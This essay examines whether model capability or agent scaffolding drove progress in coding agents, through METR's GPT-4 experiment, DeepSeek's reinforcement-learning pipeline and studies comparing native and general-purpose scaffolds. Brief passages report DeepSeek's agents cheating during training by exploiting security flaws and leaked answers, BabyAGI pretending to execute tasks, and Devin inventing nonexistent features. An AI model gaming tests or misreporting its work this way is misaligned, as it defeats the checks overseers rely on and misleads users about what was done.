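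But these programs were also poor scaffolds. Nakajima's original BabyAGI didn't carry out any of its tasks, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks." An agent that gets no results back from its actions can't detect its mistakes. In Corin's recipe test, AutoGPT's browsing tool gave a short answer to a narrow question instead of returning the page itself, and reported that the page contained nothing relevant. A better tool might have found the soup. Corin also didn't name the model he used, and he left open whether the solution would be better models or a different design.

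### The first Devin

Devin, which Cognition announced in March 2024, had a much more complete scaffold. It had its own computer with a web browser, a code editor and a command line, and it took instructions over Slack. It could install software, read documentation and run the code it wrote. If tools were the main thing GPT-4-era models lacked, Devin should have been a big step forward.

Three developers at the research company Answer.AI tried Devin on their own work for a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) reports 14 failures, three successes and three unclear results from 20 tasks. The successes were a program that moved data from the note-taking app Notion to a spreadsheet, a tracker for the positions of planets, and some research on how to build a chatbot. The developers couldn't find any pattern that predicted which tasks would work.

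In many of the failures, Devin pursued a bad plan for too long. Its testers asked it to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying and invented features that didn't exist. When they asked why a setup script wasn't passing on login keys, Devin kept examining the script and never suggested that the problem might be elsewhere, which it was. One developer spent several hours trying to get Devin to add a feature, then wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

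The Answer.AI team had better results with Cursor, a code editor in which the model writes code while a person directs each step. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), by a developer at the AI company Liquid AI, reaches a similar conclusion. It advises users to expect Devin to do 30 to 50% of a job and to break a large function into small ones that Devin can test separately. In both cases a person chose the steps and noticed dead ends, which are the skills that proponents of the model view say models lacked.

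But a trial of a finished product can't show whether its model or its scaffold was at fault. Husain and colleagues tried only 20 tasks, which they chose themselves, and some involved unusual tools that their company relied on. One of them thought that a failed task would have worked in something like Cursor, which would suggest that the tooling was at fault in that case.

Cognition changed the model inside Devin. Its *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* reports that an early version of o1 backtracked more than GPT-4o and considered more options before settling on an answer. Devin also became more likely to find the root cause of an error instead of treating the symptoms. We would expect this improvement if model capability were the bottleneck, but Cognition was testing its own product.

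### METR's experiment on GPT-4

In 2024, METR measured how much post-training and a better scaffold each improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. It wanted to know how much more dangerous a model could become if someone kept improving it after a safety test.

METR used three versions of GPT-4: one that had only been through pretraining, the one OpenAI released in March 2023, and the June 2023 update. All three had the same pretraining, so any difference between them came from post-training. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had different pretraining. METR also ran a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison.

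METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the one before.

| Scaffold | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Basic | A short prompt, a command line and a way to run Python |
| Chat | OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools |
| All tools | Extra tools for reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images, plus better prompts and fewer technical failures |
| All tools and reward model | Eight possible actions at each step, with a second model choosing the best |

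The last scaffold also used a reward model, a copy of the agent's model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

The test had 195 tasks in 12 groups. The tasks included solving programming puzzles, fixing broken servers, building a small web service, answering hard science questions and making rough numerical estimates. METR hadn't used any of them to develop its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, a limit METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

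| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Basic | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 update | Basic | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 update | All tools and reward model | 38% (± 6) |

Post-training raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points in the same basic scaffold, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. All of METR's own scaffold work added another 8 points. That gain was not statistically significant, but the margins of error are wide enough that the true gain could also be well above 8 points.

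These results also clarify the METR figures that Aschenbrenner used. GPT-4 rose from 20% at release to nearly 40%, with about 10 points coming from OpenAI's June update and only about 8 from METR's scaffolds. Those 8 points didn't come from tooling alone, because METR had to train the reward model.

METR also tried two popular open-source scaffolds, an August 2023 version of AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting). Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. This weakens the lesson people drew from AutoGPT in 2023, since some of its failures were evidently caused by AutoGPT itself rather than by GPT-4.

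### How much METR's result can support

METR listed several reasons why its numbers might be off. The most relevant here is that it spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training. That version wasn't trained to follow instructions, so it needed a worked example of how an agent behaves. Better prompts would probably have raised its score and made post-training look less important. But the score would have had to rise from 5% to about 22% for the gain from post-training to be as small as the gain from scaffolding.

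METR also chose tasks that it expected to be about the right difficulty for these agents. It kept some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at least once. This may have exaggerated the differences between agents, including those between scaffolds.

Other limitations may have led METR to underestimate how much outsiders can improve a model. It could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered few methods, and it left many obvious techniques untried. METR expected that much more improvement was possible.

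The experiment is also better evidence about agents in general than about software development, because question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the score, while coding and computer systems made up only 36%.

It's also unclear what the extra 25 points consisted of. GPT-4's exam scores were about the same before and after post-training, so post-training probably didn't teach it many new facts. Some of the gain may have come just from writing commands in the format the scaffold expected. A supporter of the tooling view could fairly say that the ability was there all along and that OpenAI only made it easier to use. The improvement between March and June is harder to explain this way, because the March version could already follow instructions. And if the useful change had to be made in the weights, a better scaffold wasn't a full substitute for it.

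### Whether better scaffolds would have changed the result

Those who see tooling as the bottleneck could object that METR tested its own scaffolds, not the best possible ones. SWE-agent improved GPT-4 Turbo's score on real bugs by more than half compared with a plain command line, a bigger proportional gain than METR got. Its designers had built it for that one kind of work, while METR's scaffolds had to handle everything from science questions to broken servers. METR also couldn't include methods such as Reflexion and LATS because its tasks didn't allow agents to submit several answers and get feedback on each.

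Running many attempts can help a lot when the agent can see how well it is doing. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* discusses RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that usually show the agent its score as it works, so a scaffold can make many independent attempts and keep the best one. Most bug reports don't come with a score like that, so the agent has to judge for itself whether a fix is right. METR tried to supply that judgment with a reward model, but it didn't produce a large gain.

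There are also reasons to doubt that METR's scaffolds were unusually weak. They were the product of about a year of development, and even the simplest one beat two well-known alternatives. A larger token budget wouldn't have helped the agents much either, since their success rates had leveled off by the end of the one they had. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), also from METR, found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds, though that test used much newer models.

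No experiment could rule out a scaffold that would have made GPT-4 a dependable software agent, because there is always another design to try. But the people looking for one had strong reasons to find it, and by August 2024 the best result OpenAI could cite was 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite. Over a few months in 2023, OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 on METR's tasks by about as much as METR's own scaffold work did, and that gain was available even with the simplest scaffold.

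## The case that models and scaffolds improved together

Developers now do much of their post-training inside an agent loop, where a model practices software tasks and training adjusts its weights based on how well it does. The scaffold limits what the model can practice, and what the model learns affects which scaffold its developers build next, so it can be hard to tell whether the model or the scaffold produced a given improvement.

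McAteer describes a cycle in which developers train a model in a scaffold, the model learns a skill that the scaffold used to supply, and the developers delete that part of the scaffold. The ReAct loop, for example, was only a prompting technique when it appeared in October 2022. A few months later, Meta's Toolformer suggested that developers could train a model to use tools instead of prompting it to, and such training has since become routine.

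### How a model learns from software tasks

In its report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in detail how it trained the model of that name using a form of reinforcement learning.

1. AI agents build a task from a public GitHub project or from a recorded session in which somebody used a coding agent. They set up the project in an isolated container and write tests. As in SWE-bench, some tests check the new behavior and others check that nothing else broke.
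2. Several agents try the task, and another reviews their attempts for faulty tests, ways to cheat, and signs that the task is too easy or too hard. A repair agent fixes the problems.
3. The model being trained attempts the task several times. Each attempt is a full run of the agent loop, in which the model can search, edit and run code.
4. The tests determine the reward for each attempt.
5. Training compares the attempts with each other and changes the weights to make the actions in the better ones more likely. The updated model then moves on to more tasks.

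For the comparison in step 5, DeepSeek subtracts the average reward for the group from each attempt's reward. If attempt *i* gets reward *r<sub>i</sub>* and the group's average is *r̄*, then:

advantage of attempt *i* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *r̄*

Suppose a model tries the Sphinx bug eight times, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. In six attempts, it wrongly treats the setting as always on and fails. In the other two, it runs the tests, sees the failure and fixes it. The average reward is 0.25, so the two successes have an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures have −0.25. Training makes everything the model did in the successful attempts somewhat more likely, including running the tests. Over thousands of tasks, training should reinforce the habits that usually help more than those that just happened to be present in successful attempts.

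If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. (DeepSeek also penalizes long reasoning, which this example leaves out.) A scaffold can therefore affect how much a model learns by changing how often it succeeds. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 2.67% of SWE-bench Lite with file retrieval and 18% with SWE-agent. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success about 20% of the time with file retrieval and 80% of the time with SWE-agent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and developers can start with easier ones, but a better scaffold would probably have given a model like GPT-4 more to learn from.

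Products also influence training. DeepSeek collects coding sessions from its employees and partners, and keeps the very complex tasks and those its model did badly on. It used a standard training algorithm and attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to larger, more varied and better-checked sets of tasks and environments. Much of the work that improved the weights was therefore software engineering, including building a system that could run millions of isolated environments at once.

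Passing the tests is an imperfect measure of skill, though. DeepSeek's agents often looked for ways to cheat during training, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws or found leaked answers on servers that distribute software packages.

### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI launched its Codex agent in May 2025 with codex-1, a version of its o3 reasoning model. According to *Introducing Codex* (2025), OpenAI trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, partly so that it would write code in a style human reviewers like and rerun tests until they pass. A scaffold could enforce the retesting by running the tests after every edit and not letting the model stop while any fail. OpenAI trained the model to do it, although the instructions it published for codex-1 also tell the model to run any checks listed in a project's guidance file.

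OpenAI reported that codex-1 did well even without custom scaffolding. This result fits McAteer's idea of absorption, but it also suggests that a skill learned in one scaffold can work outside it.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, is an example of a skill that needs both the model and the scaffold. Codex shortens long conversations through a process called compaction. The scaffold starts the compaction, and the model has to carry on from what remains. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first to be "natively trained" to keep working across several context windows in this way. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours.

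The training also included tasks meant to make the model a better collaborator in Codex's command-line program. OpenAI recommended the model only for coding in Codex or similar environments, as we would expect if the training had fitted it to its scaffold.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to condense its earlier context as the window fills (compaction), scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex, and 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 52.8%. But OpenAI ran every test with compaction on and gave the newer model a higher reasoning setting, so we can't tell from the scores how much the compaction training helped. Measuring that would require running both models at the same reasoning setting, with and without compaction. If the newer model gained more from compaction than the older one did, the extra gain would be an interaction, meaning that it came from combining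 the model and scaffold rather than from either alone.

### Gains from training in a loop

DeepSeek reports that its model kept improving on several coding benchmarks as it trained in one fixed scaffold, a minimal version of the company's own. A smaller open model, DeepSWE-Preview, suggests how large such gains can be. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, and trained it further by reinforcement learning on software tasks. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, list its score on SWE-bench Verified as 42.2%, compared with 23.0% before this training. They took both scores from earlier reports and didn't rerun the models in one scaffold, so differences in setup could account for some of the gain.

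They then tested whether the training had made models better at programming in general. They wrote three kinds of task based on Django, the Python project that supplies 46% of SWE-bench Verified, and ran the models on them without a scaffold. DeepSWE-Preview improved by 0.3 percentage points at writing a missing function, 0.8 at completing a half-written one and 4.5 at repairing a broken one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, its score fell by 0.9 points. Across seven models trained for SWE-bench, scores fell in 18 of 28 such comparisons.

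A supporter of the joint view could say that these models had learned to work in an agent loop, which tests without a loop can't detect. Post-training likewise made GPT-4 a better agent in METR's 2024 experiment without changing its exam scores much. Shibaev and colleagues think it more likely that the models had specialized in the format and workflow of one benchmark. Their tests can't fully separate the two explanations, because fixing bugs in a loop is both a useful skill and what SWE-bench measures. Each model also had only one attempt per task, so the smallest changes may be due to chance.

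### The jump in late 2025

Many programmers noticed that coding agents became much more useful around December 2025. *November Inflection* (2026), a short piece on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, attributes most of the change to new models, particularly Anthropic's Opus 4.5 used with Claude Code. It quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who thought the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line." It adds that the Christmas break gave busy people time to try the new models, so some of the jump may have come from more people paying attention.

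Lukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and used to work at OpenAI, discussed the change in a June 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *AI Research Legend’s Honest Assessment of Where We Are*. He uses Codex every day and has seen tenfold productivity gains in his own research. McAteer quotes him saying that the harness changed, post-training changed a little and new pretrained models arrived, and that it was "not that easy to pin down what did it."

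Kaiser's remark is good evidence that several things changed at once. It's weaker evidence for the joint view, because the effects of simultaneous changes can still be separated. Someone could run the new models in the old scaffolds, or the old models in the new scaffolds, and see which change made the difference.

McAteer thinks the jump came from the model and scaffold improving together. He describes two curves, one for how much the scaffold requires of the model and one for how much the model can do. In 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI pushed the first curve far above the second by using an unreliable model as an autonomous employee. Tools such as Cursor and GitHub Copilot then required less of the model by keeping a person in charge of each step. Models kept improving, and by the time o1 came out in late 2024 they could do more than these tools required. Claude Code restored the model's autonomy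 in February 2025, at about the point when the model could use it. Developers have since trained models inside their scaffolds, which McAteer describes as the curves braiding together.

This history is plausible, but the curves are a metaphor, and McAteer doesn't measure either one. They also cross ten months before the jump he is explaining, so later training has to account for the delay. Model capability seems to determine the timing in much of his account. The scaffold that worked in 2025 gave the model a command line and access to files, which Yang and colleagues had given GPT-4 Turbo a year earlier. If a simple scaffold was available throughout and became useful once models could handle it, McAteer's account is close to the view that models were the bottleneck.

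### Testing models in their native scaffolds

Experiments can test the joint view. If training fits a model to a particular scaffold, the model should do better there than in a general-purpose one. Federico Cassano of Cursor, which trained its own coding model, gives a reason to expect this. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that some of the tools an agent calls are very hard to describe succinctly to a model, and that post-training can help. Designers also fit scaffolds to models, as SWE-agent's designers did with GPT-4 Turbo.

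METR compared scaffolds in February 2026 by measuring time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model suggest several actions and rate them before the scaffold carries one out. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

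METR checked whether the native scaffolds were running out of tokens by raising the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the result barely changed. It also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. METR accepted that the Codex version might do better, but doubted it would even double the time horizon. For an earlier report, METR had tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex and seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds, even though OpenAI had trained that model partly for Codex.

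The result is somewhat relevant to the jump in late 2025, because Opus 4.5 was one of the models people credited for it. At least on METR's tasks, the model performed as well with a simple loop as with Claude Code.

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) also found no advantage in using the scaffold built by each model's developer. The benchmark has 53 tasks based on changes to SGLang, a program that companies use to run AI models for many users. Williams and colleagues ran two models three times each in mini-SWE-agent, and again in the developers' scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent had to stop after 350 steps, while the developers' scaffolds had no step limit. Williams and colleagues note that DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks (unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview), led to the same conclusion.

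*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 284 tasks involve answering questions about a codebase, writing tests, and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The study also ran each model three times and used mini-SWE-agent as the general-purpose scaffold.

| Study | Model | mini-SWE-agent | Native scaffold | Native advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
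| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5% | 73.6% (Codex) | −1.9 |
| Williams and colleagues | Opus 5 | 75.5% | 69.8% (Claude Code) | −5.7 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 43.5% (Codex) | +5.5 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Opus 4.7 | 38.9% | 41.9% (Claude Code) | +3.0 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | 31.8% | 34.9% (Claude Code) | +3.1 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.7% | 25.2% (Gemini CLI) | +1.5 |

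Several of these differences could be noise. On SWE-Serve, Codex's deficit was three successes in 159 attempts, and Claude Code's was nine. Each SWE Atlas score has a margin of error of about three points, and only GPT-5.4's gain looks too large to easily attribute to chance. Still, all four models did better in their native scaffolds on SWE Atlas, so the whole pattern is less likely to be due to chance.

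### One model in eight scaffold setups

A native scaffold can beat mini-SWE-agent just by having better tools, even if it isn't especially suited to the model, so comparing the two scaffolds can't show whether fit matters. Running each model in its own developer's scaffold and in a rival's would help show whether GPT-5.4 gains more from Codex than Opus 4.7 does.

DeepSeek did part of this by running one version of its model in eight setups, including scaffolds from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column of the table shows whether DeepSeek says it used the scaffold in training.

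| Scaffold | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Named as used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% | No |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal | 72.6% | 90.6% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard | 70.5% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (the model writes programs that call the tools) | 67.6% | 85.8% | Yes |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% | Yes |
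| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% | No |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% | Yes |

The choice of scaffold changed the score by up to 8.7 points on DeepSWE and 6.5 on Terminal-Bench, but a match between model and scaffold doesn't explain these differences well. DeepSeek's full-featured Standard scaffold did about as well as Claude Code, which another company built. Codex did about as well as OpenCode, although only OpenCode is listed among the training scaffolds. The best DeepSWE score came from mini-SWE-agent, which isn't listed either, though it closely resembles DeepSeek's Minimal scaffold because both offer only a command line.

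DeepSeek concludes that the model's skills carry over well between scaffolds, and suggests that this is because it was trained on varied tools and environments. The table also shows that changing scaffolds can move a score by more than any of the gains on SWE Atlas, even when the model's developer built neither scaffold. On DeepSWE, for example, the model scored 8.6 points higher with mini-SWE-agent than with Codex. The SWE Atlas gains could therefore reflect better tools or prompts that would help any model.

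### What could reconcile the results

Varied training is probably part of the explanation. A model trained in many scaffolds has to learn habits that work in all of them instead of relying on the quirks of one. OpenAI trained codex-1 in a variety of environments, and DeepSeek merged the weights of models it had trained in different scaffolds. Coding scaffolds also have a lot in common. Almost any model trained as a coding agent has practiced using a command line, so mini-SWE-agent is fairly familiar to it.

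The type of task may matter as well. SWE-Serve grades code by running tests, whereas SWE Atlas also has a model grade the work against a checklist that covers thoroughness and, for refactoring, whether the agent removed obsolete code. Claude Code and Codex give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks, which could help with work that is easy to leave half finished. Opus 4.7's largest gain from Claude Code was in refactoring, where it scored 48.6%, compared with 38.6% in mini-SWE-agent. But it scored lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent at writing tests (38.5% compared with 43.3%), where thoroughness also counts, so this can't be the full explanation.

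METR points out that companies build native scaffolds mainly for people who check in on the agent as it works. In its tests, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once found at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A user might have told it to try again. These benchmarks all measure agents working alone, so they could miss an advantage of native scaffolds that appears only when a person is involved.

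The studies also used different models, but model progress doesn't explain why their results disagree. METR found no clear difference with the oldest models, SWE Atlas shows gains with newer ones, and SWE-Serve shows no gain with the newest.

METR's results contain a hint of interaction between model and scaffold, though not the kind that the joint view predicts. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe. METR hasn't optimized either scaffold for a particular family of models, so a model and a scaffold can apparently suit each other without anyone having trained them together. METR compared each native scaffold with the general-purpose one that suited the model better, which made it harder to find an advantage for the native scaffold.

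### What the joint view has to concede

If native scaffolds give little advantage, supporters of the joint view have to give up the claim that the model and the scaffold can't be credited separately. For these experiments, a skill that a model learned in one scaffold and can use in another belongs to the model, because it remains when the scaffold changes. Supporters would also have to accept that the special features of products such as Claude Code and Codex probably explain little of what their models can do alone.

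The joint view is right about the history. Developers couldn't have trained these models without agent loops, tests and large numbers of isolated environments, and they used working agents to find and build many of the tasks. Some of the credit for better weights therefore belongs to the people who built that software. But the software's role in training doesn't show that a better scaffold would have been enough for GPT-4.

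Training and scaffold may still interact strongly when the scaffold requires unusual behavior. DeepSeek trained its model to work in a team, in which a lead agent delegates work to other agents and exchanges messages with them, and rewarded it for collaborating well. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, the team met the benchmark's near-complete standard in 30.0% of runs with an eight-hour limit, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary, and they compare the best team setups it observed with the best single-agent ones. To show that the gain depended on training and scaffold together, DeepSeek would also need to test the team tools with a model that wasn't trained to use them.

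## What "bottleneck" means here and what each view predicts

Some of the disagreement about models and scaffolds comes from the word "bottleneck", which people use for at least three different things:

- A blocker is something whose absence prevented success. Without an agent loop, for example, GPT-4 couldn't run a test, however well it wrote code.
- The best next improvement is the change that would have helped most at a particular date.
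- The largest contributor is whatever accounts for most of the gain since then.

Someone could consistently think that the lack of an agent loop blocked GPT-4 in March 2023, that better editing commands were the most useful thing to build in early 2024, and that better models account for most of the progress since. They would seem to support the tooling view or the model view depending on the question.

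Some people do hold such mixed views. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, a forum post written about a month after Opus 4.5 came out, asks whether programmers were using only a fraction of what coding agents could already do. One commenter thought so, and said that scaffolds could still improve a lot. For example, the commenter said Claude Code's work got much better if you simply asked it to review what it had written. But the same commenter credited models with much of the recent gain, calling Claude 3.7, released ten months earlier, "barely usable" and comparing the improvement since then to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

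### Blockers and best next improvements

Several things can block success at once, so removing one may achieve little. AutoGPT gave GPT-4 an agent loop in April 2023 but still struggled to find a soup recipe. The loop wasn't enough on its own, though it may still have been important.

If the scaffold was the only blocker, an old model should succeed in a new scaffold. If the model was the only blocker, a new model should succeed in an old scaffold. If only a new model in a new scaffold succeeds, both were blockers and there was no single bottleneck.

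The best next improvement depends on how much time and money each change takes. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) notes that developers update scaffolds much more often than companies retrain models. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training run. A new scaffold or a little post-training could therefore be the best use of the next month, even if a new pretrained model would eventually help more.

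What counts as the bottleneck also depends on who is asking. Most developers outside OpenAI could do little or nothing to change GPT-4's weights in 2023, so tooling was the obvious thing for them to work on, regardless of what was holding the field back.

Comparing the sizes of published gains doesn't solve this problem. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agents and scaffolds, lists a 24-point gain from replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, and a 15.6-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-4o. Nobody matched these changes for time or cost, so we can't tell from them whether work on models or work on scaffolds gained more for the same effort.

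### An invented example of dividing the credit

Suppose an old model in an old scaffold solves 2% of a benchmark's tasks. Changing either the model or the scaffold raises the score to 15%, and changing both raises it to 75%. (These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic clear and don't describe any real system.)

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 15% |
| New model | 15% | 75% |

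The total gain is 73 points. Whether developers change the scaffold or the model first, the first change adds 13 points and the second adds 60. Both orders have the same starting and final systems, but the second change gets more than four times as much credit as the first.

The order of releases could affect whether people remember the model or the scaffold as the cause of an improvement. Claude Code came out about nine months before Opus 4.5, so programmers who saw a jump in late 2025 already knew the scaffold and could credit the new model. If the model had come first, they might have credited the scaffold instead.

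One way to avoid the problem is to average over the possible orders, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value. In this example it gives each change:

(13 + 60) / 2 = 36.5 points

That division is fair in the sense that it treats both changes alike, but it doesn't show how much of the gain depends on having both. Each change alone added 13 points, so the method would split the gain equally whether the final score was 75% or 28%. If the two gains simply added up, the final score would be 28% (2 + 13 + 13). The other 47 points in a score of 75% appear only when both changes are present.

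There is no obvious way to divide those 47 points between the model and the scaffold. *Prevention of MS Requires Intervention on the Causes of the Disease*, a medical paper about genes and environment, compares this kind of problem to a rectangle, whose area isn't mainly due to its length or its width. But if only the length changes, all the growth in area is due to the length. So we can say how much a new model added in a given scaffold, even when we can't divide the whole score between model and scaffold.

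Research on pretraining has a similar problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefit of both depends on how much computing power a developer uses. The credit algorithms get therefore depends on the scale at which researchers measure them.

### The same example in log-odds

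Much of the 47-point extra gain disappears if we measure it differently, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the new model and new scaffold suited each other.

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a score *p*:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.892, and a score of 15% has log-odds of −1.735, so each change alone adds 2.157. If the two changes simply add up on this scale, the forecast for the new pair is:

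−3.892 + 2.157 + 2.157 = 0.422

Converting this back gives a score of about 60%. The gap between that and the actual score of 75% is 15 points, down from 47.

The forecasts differ because the same improvement in ability can add very different numbers of points, depending on the starting score. On a benchmark with a few easy tasks, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones, an agent that can do almost nothing has to improve a lot before it solves even the easy tasks. Another improvement of the same size then lets it solve many of the medium ones. For example, starting from 2%, three equal steps of 2.157 in log-odds raise the score to 15%, 60% and 93%, gains of 13, 45 and 33 points.

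Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they test two treatments together. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) defines interaction using differences, ratios and odds ratios, and notes that finding no interaction on one scale implies some on another. In the invented example, the choice of scale changes the direction of the interaction. Each change alone multiplies the score by 7.5, so applying both multipliers would give an impossible score of 112.5%. On the ratio scale, then, the new model and scaffold together did worse than expected.

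*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the difference scale, the ratio scale, or both. This matters for the joint view because some interaction will turn up whenever models and scaffolds both affect the outcome, and almost everyone accepts that they do.

Better evidence for the joint view would be a reversal, where one model does better in scaffold A and another in scaffold B. Rescaling the scores, for example to log-odds, can't remove a reversal, because the higher score stays higher. METR's preliminary finding that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe would be an example, if it holds up.

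Log-odds also seem to describe real agents better than percentages do. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analyzed public benchmark results with a statistical model in which the log-odds of solving a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. Ability is the sum of a part for the language model, a part for the scaffold, and a small adjustment for the particular pair. Bulut then hid some results and predicted them from how the same language model and the same scaffold had done elsewhere.

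| Average error, in percentage points | SWE-bench Verified (36 unseen pairs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (102 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding effects in log-odds | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Adding effects in percentages | 13.7 | 12.1 |
| Averaging the same model's other results | 7.2 | 4.9 |

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of log-odds. The percentage method added simple averages, so it counts some advantages twice if good models tend to run in good scaffolds. The last row is another reason for caution, because ignoring the scaffold worked about as well on SWE-bench Verified.

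### What each view predicts

The three views predict different results when someone changes only one part of an agent. The table gives a fairly strong version of each view because weaker versions make the same predictions in most of these cases.

| Test | Tooling view | Model view | Joint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model in a new scaffold | Large gain, bringing it close to newer models | Some gain, but it still fails most hard tasks | Small gain or even a loss, because the model never learned to use the scaffold |
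| New model in a minimal scaffold | Much worse than in a full scaffold | Nearly as good as in a full scaffold | Worse than in its native scaffold, unless it also trained in a minimal one |
| Weak model in the best scaffold | Can match a strong model in a simple scaffold | Stays well behind the strong model | Does well only if it trained in a similar scaffold |
| Scaffold gaps as models improve | Stay large or grow, as better models make use of more tools | Shrink, as models learn to do without help | Shrink between familiar scaffolds but remain for unfamiliar ones |
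| Source of the next gains | Better scaffolds and more skillful use of existing models | Better pretraining and post-training | Training models to work in new kinds of scaffold |

Experiments with an old model, such as the original GPT-4, test something different from experiments with a weak model, which may be recent, such as a small, cheap one trained extensively as a coding agent. The recent model may have learned habits that GPT-4 never did.

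The most direct test of what held GPT-4 back is to run it in a modern scaffold. But it could do poorly because the scaffold's instructions don't fit in its context window, so a fair test would let someone adapt the scaffold to the model first. A poor result also wouldn't distinguish the model view from the joint view. For that, we would need to know whether new models do well in a scaffold they weren't trained in.

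Shrinking scaffold gaps can also be misleading. Suppose a scaffold raises one model's score from 50% to 62%. The same gain in log-odds would raise a stronger model's score from 95% to only 97%. The gap would shrink from 12 points to two, even though the scaffold helps both models equally in log-odds. To support the model view, the gap would also have to shrink in log-odds, or on harder tasks where the stronger model still has room to improve.

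Predictions about where the next gains will come from depend heavily on the date. Zhang (2026), in *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, thinks focusing on bigger and better neural networks was a good bet for most of the period since 2017. He now expects more from scaffolds because existing models have become so good that people are "severely" underusing them. This supports the tooling view for the future but not for 2023. He also plans to keep training models for his own scaffold, which lets a model call itself repeatedly to handle very long inputs, so part of his prediction fits the joint view.

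### Three years of scaffolds or six months of models

The 2025 post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that current models have a lot of ability that nobody has yet found out how to use. Its author, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, pointed out that people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after its release, through better prompts and scaffolds and closer study. The author said companies were now rushing on to new models before they understood the old ones, and worried that a model could seem safe in testing but turn out to be dangerous once someone found a better way to use it.

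In the comments, one supporter said that models were much better at coding with Cursor and Claude Code than without them, mainly because of the tools' scaffolding. A skeptic replied that Claude Opus 4 had scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% without that restriction. The skeptic also cited METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's post-training improved GPT-4 far more than METR's scaffold work did.

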